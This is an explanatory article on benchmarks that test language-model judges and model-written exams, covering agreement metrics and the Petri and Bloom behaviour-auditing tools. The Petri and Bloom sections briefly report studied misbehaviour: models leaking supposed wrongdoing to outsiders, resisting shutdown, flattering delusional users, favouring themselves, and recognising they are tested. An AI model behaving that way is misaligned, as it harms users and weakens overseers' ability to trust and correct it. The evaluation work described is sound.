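# Language-Model-as-an-Examiner and LLM-as-a-Judge Benchmarks: What Each Tests About Model Evaluators

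## The two kinds of benchmark and how agreement is measured

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems, such as GPT-4 or Claude, that write text in reply to text. A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare these models. Many benchmarks consist of questions with short answers, which a simple program can mark. A program cannot easily mark answers to open questions, because a good explanation of inflation, for example, can take many forms and no answer key lists them all. People can grade such answers, but they are slow and expensive, so language models now do much of the grading, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge". Two kinds of benchmark are relevant to whether those grades can be trusted. In one, a model sets an exam for other models and marks it. In the other, researchers check a model's marking against human votes or a record of the right answers.

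### Writing, answering and marking

Both kinds of benchmark involve writing questions, answering them and marking the answers. A respondent is a model that answers the questions, and an evaluator is a model that marks or compares respondents' answers. An evaluator is called an examiner if it also writes the questions and a judge if it does not.

*Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner* (Bai, Ying and colleagues, 2023) uses OpenAI's GPT-4 as the examiner, which both asks the questions and marks the answers. In one exchange, it asked which material manufacturers mainly use to make semiconductor devices. Flan-T5, a smaller Google model, answered "Silicon", and the examiner marked the answer right. It then asked what advantages silicon has. Flan-T5 replied that silicon is a nonrenewable resource and the most abundant element on Earth, and the examiner marked that wrong.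 The exam yields a score for Flan-T5.

Suppose the semiconductor question appeared in a judge benchmark instead. The benchmark would include the question, two answers (say, "silicon" and "copper") and a label marking "silicon" as better. GPT-4 would only have to choose between the answers, and it would earn a point for choosing "silicon". The models that wrote the answers would not be scored.

A model-written exam measures the respondents, while a judge benchmark measures the evaluator. If GPT-4 misunderstood semiconductors, its mistakes would lower Flan-T5's score in the exam and its own score in the judge benchmark. Researchers who use such exams mostly assume that the evaluator is sound. Bai and colleagues compared GPT-4's marks with those of people, but only on a sample of 100 of the exam's 10,000 questions. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) says that common practice effectively treats model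 judges as perfectly accurate. The error bars around such scores account for chance in the selection of questions, but not for uncertainty about the marking.

The two kinds of benchmark differ in what they rank, not in who writes the questions. *RankJudge* (2026) generates pairs of synthetic conversations in which one is unambiguously worse, but it is still a judge benchmark because its output is a leaderboard of 21 judges.

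*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a well-known set of 80 two-part questions, written by hand, that is used to test both chatbots and judges. In the chatbot test, GPT-4 marks each reply out of ten, and the average is the chatbot's score (7.94 for GPT-3.5, for instance). In the judge test, researchers count how often a judge agrees with human votes on which of two chatbots answered better, using about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. The phrase "MT-Bench results" can refer to either test. The paper also introduced Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the reply they prefer.

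### Marking formats

An evaluator can score answers one at a time or compare them in pairs. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 3 on accuracy, coherence, factuality and comprehensiveness, and then from 1 to 5 overall. In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator sees two answers to the same question and says which is better, usually with the option of a tie. In some versions, it also says whether the winner is better or much better.

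Ranking puts several answers in order. An evaluator could rank the whole list at once, although Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* that few benchmarks work this way. Bai and colleagues built their rankings from pairwise comparisons using merge sort, a standard sorting procedure that skips comparisons whose outcome earlier ones already imply. For eight respondents, it needs at most 17 comparisons per question, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair.

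Pairwise comparison usually takes far more judgments than single-answer scoring. With *m* questions and *n* models, scoring each answer once takes *mn* judgments, while comparing every pair in both orders takes *mn*(*n* − 1). For MT-Bench's 80 questions and six models, that is 480 scores against 2,400 comparisons. Evaluators often reduce the number of comparisons by comparing each model with only one fixed opponent. Zheng and colleagues warn that single-answer scores can miss small differences between two answers and are likely to change more than pairwise verdicts when the judge is replaced.

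Any of these formats can include a reference answer, a solution that the evaluator sees while it marks. Zheng and colleagues had the judge first solve the problem by itself, then showed it that solution as the reference. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, used the established answers from existing question sets. The source matters because a judge that has made a mistake in its own reference answer may well mark correct work as wrong.

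### Asking twice with the answers reversed

Pairwise judges are prone to position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred GPT-3.5's answer when that answer came first, but switched to the other model's answer when the order was reversed. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order the second time.

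Researchers then have to decide how to score two conflicting verdicts. Zheng and colleagues declare a winner only if the judge picks the same answer both times, and call everything else a tie. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that pairs a right answer with a wrong one, counts contradictory verdicts as errors. It also counts two ties as an error, but it counts one vote for the right answer plus one tie as a success.

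These rules change what a score means. Under the JudgeBench rule, a judge that guessed independently at random each time would be right both times in 25% of cases, compared with 50% for a single guess. A judge that always chose the first answer would score zero on JudgeBench and produce only ties on MT-Bench. In a large study, researchers can also ask once and assign positions at random, which leaves the position bias in each verdict but spreads it evenly across the models.

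### Raw agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two evaluators, human or model, give the same verdict. The treatment of ties alone can change this figure by nearly twenty points. On the first-round questions of MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 66% of the time when ties counted as a verdict, and 85% of the time when Zheng and colleagues left them out. Random guessing would give about 33% with ties and 50% without them. The higher figure also covers fewer votes, 859 instead of 1,343. Leaving out ties also removes the cases in which position bias appeared, because a judge that contradicts itself when the order of the answers is reversed is recorded as giving a tie.

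Measured agreement also depends on the human standard used. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so agreement among the humans is 33%. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, or 67%. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with one another simply by siding with the majority, as Zheng and colleagues point out about their own figures. The choice of standard can make a large difference in medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a judge that scored 0.83 when it had to match at least one expert and 0.51 when it had to match the majority of experts.

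### Cohen's kappa

A deeper problem with raw agreement is that some of it comes free. Take 100 pairs of answers in which humans prefer answer A 80 times and answer B 20 times, and a judge that says A every time without reading anything. Raw agreement is 80%. Cohen's kappa is a measure that subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

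Each verdict's contribution to chance agreement is the share of cases in which one evaluator gives it times the share in which the other does. Here the contributions are 0.8 × 1 for answer A and 0.2 × 0 for answer B, which add up to 80%. Observed agreement is also 80%, so kappa is 0, and the judge has shown no ability to tell good answers from bad.

If a judge and the humans each choose A 80 times and B 20 times, and they agree on 90 of the 100 pairs, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 and kappa is 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69. If both had split their verdicts evenly between A and B, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Lopsided labels raise chance agreement, which makes a given percentage less impressive. On the customary scale, kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", those from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial", and those above 0.80 are "almost perfect".

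RewardBench is a collection of answer pairs, one preferred and one rejected. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that the standard program for loading it puts every preferred answer in position A. As with a judge that always chooses A, observed agreement then equals chance agreement, so kappa is 0 however good the judge is. After Norman and colleagues shuffled the positions, their 21 judges had kappas between 0.62 and 0.90.

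Their headline result is that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge, and they conclude that 85% agreement there amounts to a kappa of about 0.48. But with three equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.78. The discrepancy probably arises because their percentages leave out ties while their kappas include them. On the same assumption of equally common verdicts, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement, close to what Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties counted. Much of the gap between raw agreement and kappa therefore seems to come from the treatment of ties, and the rest from chance agreement.

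Neither raw agreement nor a chance-corrected measure such as kappa is safe to read alone. Kappa can fall sharply when nearly all cases carry the same label, even if two evaluators rarely differ. For example, if two people agree on 49 of 50 items and one of them used a single label throughout, kappa is 0. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its human checks used deliberately lopsided sets. It instead reports raw agreement and two alternatives that are more reliable on such sets. *Judging the Judges* (2024) recommends percent agreement together with Scott's pi, which is related to kappa but estimates chance agreement from the two evaluators' pooled verdicts.

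### Correlation

When marks are numbers, researchers often report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together. Pearson's *r* uses the marks themselves, while Spearman's rho uses their rank order. Kendall's tau is based on pairs of items. It subtracts the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders from the number they put in the same order, then divides by the total number of pairs (when there are no ties).

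A judge's scores can correlate perfectly with human scores without ever agreeing with them. This happens if people give four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 points and the judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The judge and the people differ in severity, which is how harshly an evaluator marks on average. This difference is harmless if the only aim is to rank the answers, but serious if there is a pass mark. Han and colleagues tested 54 judges against human markers and found that 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80, but nine of those failed a stricter test based on kappa.

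### Agreement on answers and agreement on models

Most people who use a judge care more about which model is better than about any single answer. They combine many verdicts into a ranking by averaging scores, counting wins, or fitting the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each model's strength and uses it to predict how often that model beats each rival. A benchmark can therefore test a judge at the item level, on its verdicts about single answers or pairs of answers, or at the model level, on the ranking it produces.

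A judge that agrees with people more often on single answers can still be worse at ranking models. Suppose people prefer model X to model Y in 60% of comparisons, and a judge reverses 30% of their verdicts at random. That judge still prefers X, in 54% of comparisons. Now suppose people prefer X by only 52% to 48%, and another judge matches their verdict 95% of the time but makes all its errors in Y's favour. This judge prefers X in only 47% of comparisons, so it ranks the two models wrongly. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, built a benchmark around this point, arguing that tests which ignore which model wrote each answer overlook a judge's bias for or against particular models.

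Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured both levels on the same data and found that weak agreement on single verdicts could accompany either a good or a poor ranking. Five judges evaluated 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine models, each in both orders. On single verdicts, the median kappa against the human votes was 0.22. This figure is on the low side because Han and Kim dropped comparisons that voters had called ties but counted the judges' ties as disagreements. Two of the judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, still ranked the nine models almost as the voters did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89, or 2 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order. GPT-6 Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off, had a tau of 0.17, or 15 pairs in the wrong order.

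A high correlation over a whole leaderboard can also make a judge look better than it is, because models that differ greatly in quality are easy to rank. When Gao and colleagues computed Kendall's tau only over pairs of models with similar human ratings, it fell sharply. This matters because people most need a judge's help when models are close in quality. Similarly, *The Progress Illusion* (2025) reports that evaluators using a single fixed reference ranked models well only within particular ranges of ability, even where the overall correlation was high.

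### Preference labels and correctness labels

All of these measures compare a judge's verdicts with labels, and the kind of label matters. Preference labels record which answer a person liked better, while correctness labels record which answer is right, as determined by an answer key, a test program or an expert check.

The difference may be slight for everyday requests. Tan and colleagues argue that it grows with difficulty, because voters who lack the time or knowledge to check a proof or code may choose the answer that is longer or sounds more plausible. They propose that a judge should consider first whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and finally whether its style is pleasing. For example, if a model is asked for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" should beat "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't attempt the question. "Madrid" should beat both, even if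 it is written in a duller style.

In July 2026 Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, measured how closely human preference tracks factual accuracy. It extracted over two million factual claims from answers on which people had voted and had AI search agents check them. Models that people preferred were only slightly more factual, and Arena calls the two signals "largely orthogonal", meaning that one is a poor predictor of the other. People may vote for a long answer full of facts even if it contains errors, and they rarely vote for a refusal to answer, which contains none. Although Arena's checks were calibrated against verified examples, models made them, so they are weaker evidence than an answer key.

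A judge that disagrees with human voters may therefore be worse than they are, or better. In Han and Kim's study, the two larger Claude models agreed with voters less than Haiku did. One possible reason is that they gave more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but the votes don't show whether this is so. Norman and colleagues' figures show how much a judge's rank can depend on the type of label. Ranked by kappa among 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, which uses preference labels, and twentieth on JudgeBench, which uses correctness labels. MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Some of that movement is probably noise, since a small difference in kappa can change a judge's rank by several places on MT-Bench, where all 21 judges score between 0.38 and 0.51, whereas on JudgeBench they range from 0.27 to 0.88.

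## One model writes the exam and marks it

Labels of either kind take time to collect, and once researchers publish them, models may be trained on the answers. In 2023, Bai and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by having GPT-4 write new questions and mark the answers from its own knowledge. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4 and all the models it examined, so the scores are now of historical interest. Researchers still use the design, most visibly in tests of how models behave.

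### Why GPT-4 chose its own questions

The idea came from a small pilot study in which Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to mark 100 answers right or wrong. LLaMA-13B, an early Meta model, had written the answers to questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. GPT-4 marked 18 of the 100 incorrectly.

In one case, LLaMA had to name the first earthquake early warning system. It answered "ShakeAlert", a much later American system, and GPT-4 marked it right. The dataset's key gives the Mexican Seismic Alert System, from 1991. GPT-4 also got the question wrong when it had to answer it, giving "P-wave alarm system". Bai and colleagues attribute the 18 errors mainly to such gaps in the evaluator's knowledge.

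The only other published case is less convincing. Asked when the United States stopped making two-dollar bills, LLaMA answered 1966. GPT-4 marked that wrong and the human annotators marked it right, so it counts as one of GPT-4's errors. But the dataset's key describes the bill as a current denomination, and GPT-4 answered that nobody had officially discontinued it. The government stopped printing the bill in 1966 and started again in 1976, so both answers are defensible and the problem is mostly the question. Some of the 18 errors may therefore reflect bad questions or human mistakes, but two examples are too few to tell how many.

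If an evaluator marks badly because it lacks knowledge, a natural remedy is to let it ask only questions it can answer. But answering a question and marking other answers to it are different skills, and later experiments have tested them separately. Bai and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the remedy guarantees a thorough understanding of the marking.

### How the exam works

To build their exam, LMExamQA, Bai and colleagues drew 1,000 domains at random from the Google Trends category list, which includes cosmetic surgery, bicycle accessories and cable television providers. They prompted GPT-4 to write ten questions on each domain, three with answers of up to 20 words and seven harder ones with answers of up to 100 words. The prompt also told GPT-4 to write only questions it could answer confidently. Bai and colleagues describe no later step for removing questions that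 didn't meet this requirement.

They sorted the 10,000 questions into three cognitive levels, borrowed from educational theory:

- Memorisation questions (22%) ask for a fact, such as which organisation publishes the World Economic Outlook.
- Comprehension questions (43%) ask what, why or how, for instance how towing capacity affects a truck's performance.
- Analysis questions (35%) ask about effects, comparisons or pros and cons, such as the impact of divorce on children.

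In Natural Questions, by contrast, 78% of the items are at the memorisation level. GPT-4 also assigned these levels, and its labels matched hand labels on 85 of 100 sampled questions.

GPT-4 then marked every answer on the four three-point scales and the five-point overall scale, and separately ranked the respondents' answers by merge sort. The marking prompt contained no reference answer. It instructed GPT-4 to assume its own answer to the question was the truth but to output only the scores, so GPT-4 never had to write that answer.

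A published example suggests that the marks were somewhat unstable. Asked for the most common types of cosmetic surgery, Google's Flan-UL2 named breast augmentation, eyelid surgery and rhinoplasty. GPT-4 gave the answer top marks on every scale. But in its written explanation of the marks, GPT-4 gave it 2 out of 3 for comprehensiveness and 4 out of 5 overall, because the answer could have mentioned liposuction or a tummy tuck. The one-point difference matters because the exam's main result is the percentage of answers that earn a 5.

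The exam also had a second round, modelled on a job interview. When a respondent got a question right, GPT-4 could write a deeper follow-up on the same topic. The respondent saw the follow-up without the earlier exchange, because most of the models could not handle a conversation.

### What the eight respondents scored

Six of the eight respondents had little or no training on real conversations. Bai and colleagues tested them both with and without five sample questions and answers in the prompt. The other two, Vicuna-13B and OpenAI's ChatGPT, were chatbots and received no samples. The table shows the percentage of answers that received full marks. For the first six, these are the results with samples.

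| Respondent | All questions | Memorisation | Comprehension | Analysis | Follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | 24.8 | 64.4 | 20.1 | 7.0 | 17.0 |
| BLOOMZ | 25.5 | 58.5 | 23.2 | 8.6 | 17.5 |
| Flan-T5 | 26.0 | 62.7 | 21.4 | 9.7 | 15.1 |
| GLM-130B | 33.3 | 60.7 | 31.9 | 18.7 | 18.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 54.3 | 83.9 | 53.2 | 38.1 | 43.1 |
| LLaMA-65B | 62.9 | 88.2 | 62.7 | 48.1 | 53.2 |
| Vicuna-13B | 96.5 | 89.9 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 92.4 |
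| ChatGPT | 99.3 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100 |

The most informative comparison is between LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, because Vicuna is LLaMA with further training on 70,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. That training raised its memorisation score by only 6 points but its analysis score by 60. Bai and colleagues reasonably conclude that the training did more to teach Vicuna how to answer than to teach it new facts. The effects of the sample answers also suggest this. They tripled the six weaker models' analysis scores on average, while raising their memorisation scores by 17%, and they could hardly have supplied the missing knowledge because they covered topics such as household pests and sleepwear.

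So on the harder questions, full marks depended heavily on knowing what a complete answer looks like. All eight respondents scored over 80 out of 100 for coherence and factuality, and they differed mainly in comprehensiveness. Part of Vicuna's gain may come from style, since Bai and colleagues found in another test that GPT-4 tended to favour ChatGPT's phrasing.

Vicuna and ChatGPT both had nearly perfect scores, but when GPT-4 compared their answers directly, ChatGPT won 68% of the time. Bai and colleagues therefore recommend direct comparisons for strong models. Scores can bunch near the maximum whenever an examiner asks only questions it can confidently answer, because a model close to the examiner in ability will find most of them easy.

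In the follow-up round, which covered 1,000 answers that had earned full marks, the six weaker respondents all scored lower than before. Much of the drop probably came from a change in the type of question, though Bai and colleagues suggest that these models had sometimes recalled a text without understanding it. The published follow-ups all ask for explanations, such as how trapping differs from double-teaming in basketball, and none asks for a single fact. Without the memorisation questions, LLaMA-65B's first-round score falls to about 56% and BLOOMZ's to about 17%, close to their follow-up scores. Only GLM-130B then shows a large drop, from about 26% to 18.6%.

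These figures are still odd, because every follow-up concerned a topic on which the respondent had just given an excellent answer, and that should have helped. Someone who can name the usual defensive strategies in basketball can generally describe them too. Bai and colleagues note that the models' knowledge was not connected in this way, and they regard this as a basic difference from human knowledge.

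### Whether the questions had leaked

Fresh questions are useful only if the models being tested have not already seen them. GPT-4 might have reproduced questions from its training data, and other models may have trained on the same data. Developers rarely publish their training data, so Bai and colleagues searched two likely sources. They looked up 100 of the questions on Google and took the most similar query for each. They also searched the Flan collection, 15 million training examples that developers often use to teach models to follow instructions.

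"Language-Model-as-an-Examiner" compared GPT-4's questions with web queries and Flan examples using ROUGE-L, a similarity score from 0 to 1 that reflects how many words two texts share in the same order. The average was 0.293 for the closest web queries and 0.046 for the closest Flan examples, so GPT-4 evidently did not copy most of its questions from either source.

The check is weaker evidence of whether the answers were familiar. One of GPT-4's questions was how the rise of e-commerce had affected grocery and food retail, and the closest web query was "How has e-commerce changed the retail industry?" Bai and colleagues argue that the added detail makes memorised text insufficient, but a model that had learned a good answer to the web query would have most of what it needed to answer GPT-4's version. An examiner limited to its own knowledge will also tend to generate questions about widely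 covered subjects, and other models will have been trained on much of the same material. The design has one clear advantage over a fixed test, because anyone who suspects a leak can use the examiner to generate a new set of questions.

### What people checked about GPT-4

In one of two human checks on the examiner, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 100 of its own questions, chosen at random, and experts judged every answer correct. This is good evidence that GPT-4 mostly followed the instruction to ask questions it could answer. The result is still compatible with as many as 300 wrong answers among the 10,000 questions, because at that 3% error rate a sample of 100 would contain no errors about one time in twenty. The check also didn't test GPT-4's marking.

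The other check tested GPT-4's marking. For each of 100 questions, Bai and colleagues picked three respondents' answers at random, and annotators scored them from 1 to 5 and ranked them. This produced 300 scores and 300 pairwise comparisons. GPT-4's overall scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.633 and a Kendall's tau of 0.554 with the human scores. In the pairwise comparisons, it agreed with the annotators 85.3% of the time. Older automatic measures did much worse. BLEU, which measures word overlap, had the highest Spearman correlation among them at 0.318, and none agreed with the annotators in more than 53.3% of comparisons, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

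These figures probably make GPT-4 look somewhat better than it is, because the annotators' sheet showed GPT-4's own answer next to the three answers they had to mark, along with a column for whether GPT-4's answer was correct. An annotator who has just read a fluent, correct answer is likely to judge the others against it, as the prompt told GPT-4 to do. The instructions recommended a web search for each question and advised against getting a reference answer from a language model, which should have limited the effect. Measuring how much would require a second group of annotators who had not seen GPT-4's answers.

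Choosing answers at random also made many of the comparisons easy, since a typical one might pair ChatGPT with Flan-T5. Eight respondents can form 28 pairs, so only about 11 of the 300 comparisons would have been between ChatGPT and Vicuna. The human check therefore provides almost no support for the 68% win rate, which is the exam's only real finding about its two best respondents.

The correlations also did not test how strictly GPT-4 marked, although the percentages in the table depend on where it drew the line between a 4 and a 5. ChatGPT's 99.3% may reflect good answers or lenient marking. Bai and colleagues knew that a single examiner could be biased, and they also ran a smaller exam in which several models questioned and marked one another.

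### Questions taken from documents

An examiner that lacks knowledge can also get it from a text. *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool that turns a user's documents into an exam. It is meant for people who want to test models on material that no benchmark covers, such as agricultural manuals or company records.

The tool divides each document into passages and writes a summary of the whole. Several models then read a passage with the summary and write questions, answers and supporting quotations. A program discards questions whose quotations don't match the passage closely enough. Another step merges questions that are nearly the same and gives more weight to points that many of them covered. The answer key is therefore based on the document rather than the examiner's memory. But matching quotations shows only that the evidence exists, and a model can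 quote a passage accurately and still draw the wrong answer from it.

Shashidhar and colleagues therefore had people check question validity, which Bai and colleagues had not tested separately. Twenty trained annotators rated 2,000 questions, with three rating each one. A question counted as valid if the majority found it clear, sensible, answerable from the passage and supported by its quotations. About 85% passed. The annotators agreed well, scoring 0.71 on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa.

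Validity varied with the model that wrote the questions. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest validity, at 96%, but its questions were repetitive and often routine. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B covered a much wider range of topics, with somewhat lower validity. Choosing the question writer by validity alone could therefore produce a valid but narrow exam.

To test the exam as a whole, Shashidhar and colleagues tried to reproduce part of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects. For each of seven subjects, they gave the tool a few Wikipedia pages, and it wrote a new set of questions in under five minutes for less than two dollars. Averaged over the subjects, the models came out in the same order as on the original test, a Spearman correlation of 1. (The paper refers to eight models but only seven averages.) Scores on single subjects agreed much less, with a Pearson correlation of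 only 0.38 between the old and new scores over the 56 combinations of model and subject. An exam of this kind may therefore be good enough to rank models in general but a poor guide to which is stronger in a single subject such as anatomy, which is a problem because the tool is meant to test special subjects.

The models also scored lower on the new questions than on the old ones. Shashidhar and colleagues take this to mean that the new questions were harder. Some may have been, but flawed questions would lower scores too.

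They went further than Bai and colleagues to prevent leakage, assembling over 7,000 documents published after 1 March 2025 so that the text could not be in the training data of earlier models. The collection will soon be out of date, since newer models may well have been trained on it, but a user can build another from more recent documents.

The marking has had less scrutiny than the questions. In the MMLU experiment, a program checked which option the respondent had chosen, so no evaluator was involved. For open answers, Shashidhar and colleagues recommend a panel of judges that sees the source passage and compares respondents in pairs, considering each pair in both orders. These precautions are sensible, but neither the MMLU experiment nor the annotators tested the panel, since the annotators rated questions and not verdicts.

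### Petri and tests of behaviour

Model-written exams can also test behaviour, such as whether a model deceives its users or helps them do harm. These tests cannot have an answer key, and writing them by hand is slow because each one needs a believable situation with emails, files and people.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, released a tool called Petri for this purpose in October 2025. It divides the examiner's work between an "auditor" model, which creates the situation, and a judge, which marks the transcript. A person supplies only a short "seed" instruction. In one example from the tool's current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the seed is a paragraph about flattering a user who is having a manic episode. From that paragraph, the auditor invents the user, writes the respondent's background instructions and conducts the conversation, which lasts up to 30 turns by default.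 It also makes up the output of any tools the respondent tries to use. If the respondent resists, the auditor can go back and try another approach. The judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, citing specific messages as evidence.

Petri's auditor reacts to what each respondent does, so no two respondents get exactly the same exam. In LMExamQA, all eight respondents faced the same first-round questions. A difference between two Petri scores may therefore come from the respondents, the judge, or the auditor testing one respondent harder.

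Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional" and advised users to read the transcripts as well as the scores. Readers can see in a transcript what a model did, whatever score the judge gave it. In one set of tests, for example, models working for invented companies found evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Some tried to report it to outsiders even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

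Relying on the averages takes more trust. When Petri launched, Anthropic conceded that its judges often share an underlying model with the respondents and may be biased as a result (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) depended less on any one model. It used 181 seeds and two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which gave 362 transcripts for each respondent. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each marked all of them. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results. They come from the two companies that supplied the auditors, and Opus 4.5 was also one of the three judges. That doesn't prove favouritism, since newer models generally did better, but separate rankings from each judge would help to rule it out. Anthropic warns against reading much into the absolute scores, because they depend on how many of the seeds invite a given behaviour.

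Neither announcement gives a figure for how well the judges agree with people. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, provide some evidence for one dimension, evaluation awareness, meaning a respondent's recognition that it is being tested. They hand-labelled 65 transcripts that showed possible signs of it and compared several versions of the judge with their labels. A judge that scored one dimension at a time matched the human labels better than Petri's default judge, which scores every dimension at once. Because the sample contained only flagged transcripts, it can reveal false alarms but provides little evidence about cases the flagging missed.

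Ahlqvist and colleagues switched to the better judge for evaluation awareness. They kept the default judge for "concerning", Petri's broad measure of bad behaviour, because that score summarises the other dimensions marked in the same call. The "concerning" score therefore had no human check of its own, and it came from the version of the judge that had done worse on evaluation awareness, the only dimension they checked.

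These gaps matter because developers and governments rely on Petri. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since released a third version and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will regard the results as neutral. This independence removes one reason to doubt the scores, but they still need to be compared with human judgments.

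### Bloom and a closer check on the judge

Petri 3.0 also incorporates Bloom, a tool that Anthropic researchers had released separately. Petri looks for many kinds of bad behaviour, while Bloom measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages, in which a model analyses a description of the behaviour, devises situations that might bring it out, simulates the user and any tools in each situation, and scores the transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

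Gupta and colleagues applied Bloom to 16 models and four behaviours, including resisting shutdown and going along with a user's delusions. Claude Opus 4.1 carried out all four stages, so the design had a single examiner, like that of Bai and colleagues, but used conversations instead of questions.

They checked the marking more directly than the Petri announcements do. They labelled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and had a range of models score them. Opus 4.1's scores were closest to the human ones, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most at the two ends of the scale, which helps because the measure mainly separates clear cases from the rest.

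A correlation of 0.86 is high, but 40 transcripts is a small sample, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. Each behaviour had only three or four transcripts, too few to show whether the judge is reliable on it. Gupta and colleagues chose transcripts from across the range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. They also point out that they had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of these two Claude models, which probably gave both an advantage over the other candidates.

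Another test checked, without human marks, whether Bloom could tell altered models from the originals. The researchers altered the models by instructing them to behave in ten unusual ways, such as flattering users or defending the moral worth of objects. The judge did not see the instructions. Bloom gave the altered and original models clearly different scores in nine of the ten cases. The exception was self-promotion, and when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the original model already promoted itself about as much as the altered one. The labels in this test are closer to correctness labels than to preference labels, since the researchers knew which models they had altered. The test is also fairly easy, because a model instructed to flatter everyone is likely to be more blatant than one with a slight natural tendency to flatter.

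Judges also differ in how consistently they score. Gupta and colleagues had each judge score the same 50 transcripts five times. The Claude judges, especially Sonnet 4, almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's scores often varied. Such variation adds noise to every comparison, though a consistent judge can still be wrong.

Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom where the score depends on objective correctness, such as whether a proof is valid or a program works, because the judge may be unable to tell. They recommend it for matters of degree, such as flattery or bias.

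The choice of model to write and act out the situations also affects the results. One model had been altered to become increasingly cheerful during a conversation. When GPT-5 played the user, the altered and original models differed by about 1 point on the ten-point scale, compared with about 6 points when other models played the user. A poor examiner can fail to bring out a behaviour that the model has, and better marking would not fix this.

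Changing the set-up can also change the rankings. Gupta and colleagues measured how strongly four Claude models favoured themselves when choosing between options, and compared the rankings across set-ups using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if they don't agree at all. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, but only 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning the examiner did. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every version, while the order of the other three changed considerably.

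## Models examine and mark one another

An exam with a single examiner reflects that model's gaps and biases, and Bai and colleagues found signs of both. They had four models write questions on the same 20 domains and mapped the questions by meaning. Within a domain, each model's questions tended to fall in a different part of the map, so any one model would have left some of the domain uncovered. GPT-4's bias toward ChatGPT's phrasing could also affect every mark in an exam that GPT-4 marked alone. Bai and colleagues therefore proposed the peer exam, in which several models write questions, answer them and mark one another's answers. They hoped the group would cover more of each domain and that individual biases would cancel out.

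### The 2023 peer exam

Bai and colleagues tried this with four chatbots: Anthropic's small Claude Instant, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Vicuna-13B. Each wrote 100 difficult questions, five per domain, and marked the other three models' answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that received full marks. For the last row, they first scaled up each examiner's figures so that the highest became 100.

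| Examiner | Claude's answers | ChatGPT's answers | Bard's answers | Vicuna's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | – | 41 | 41 | 42 |
| ChatGPT | 98 | – | 99 | 98 |
| Bard | 100 | 100 | – | 99 |
| Vicuna | 96 | 95 | 92 | – |
| Average | 98.0 | 78.6 | 77.3 | 79.6 |
| Rescaled average | 99.7 | 98.9 | 97.8 | 99.3 |

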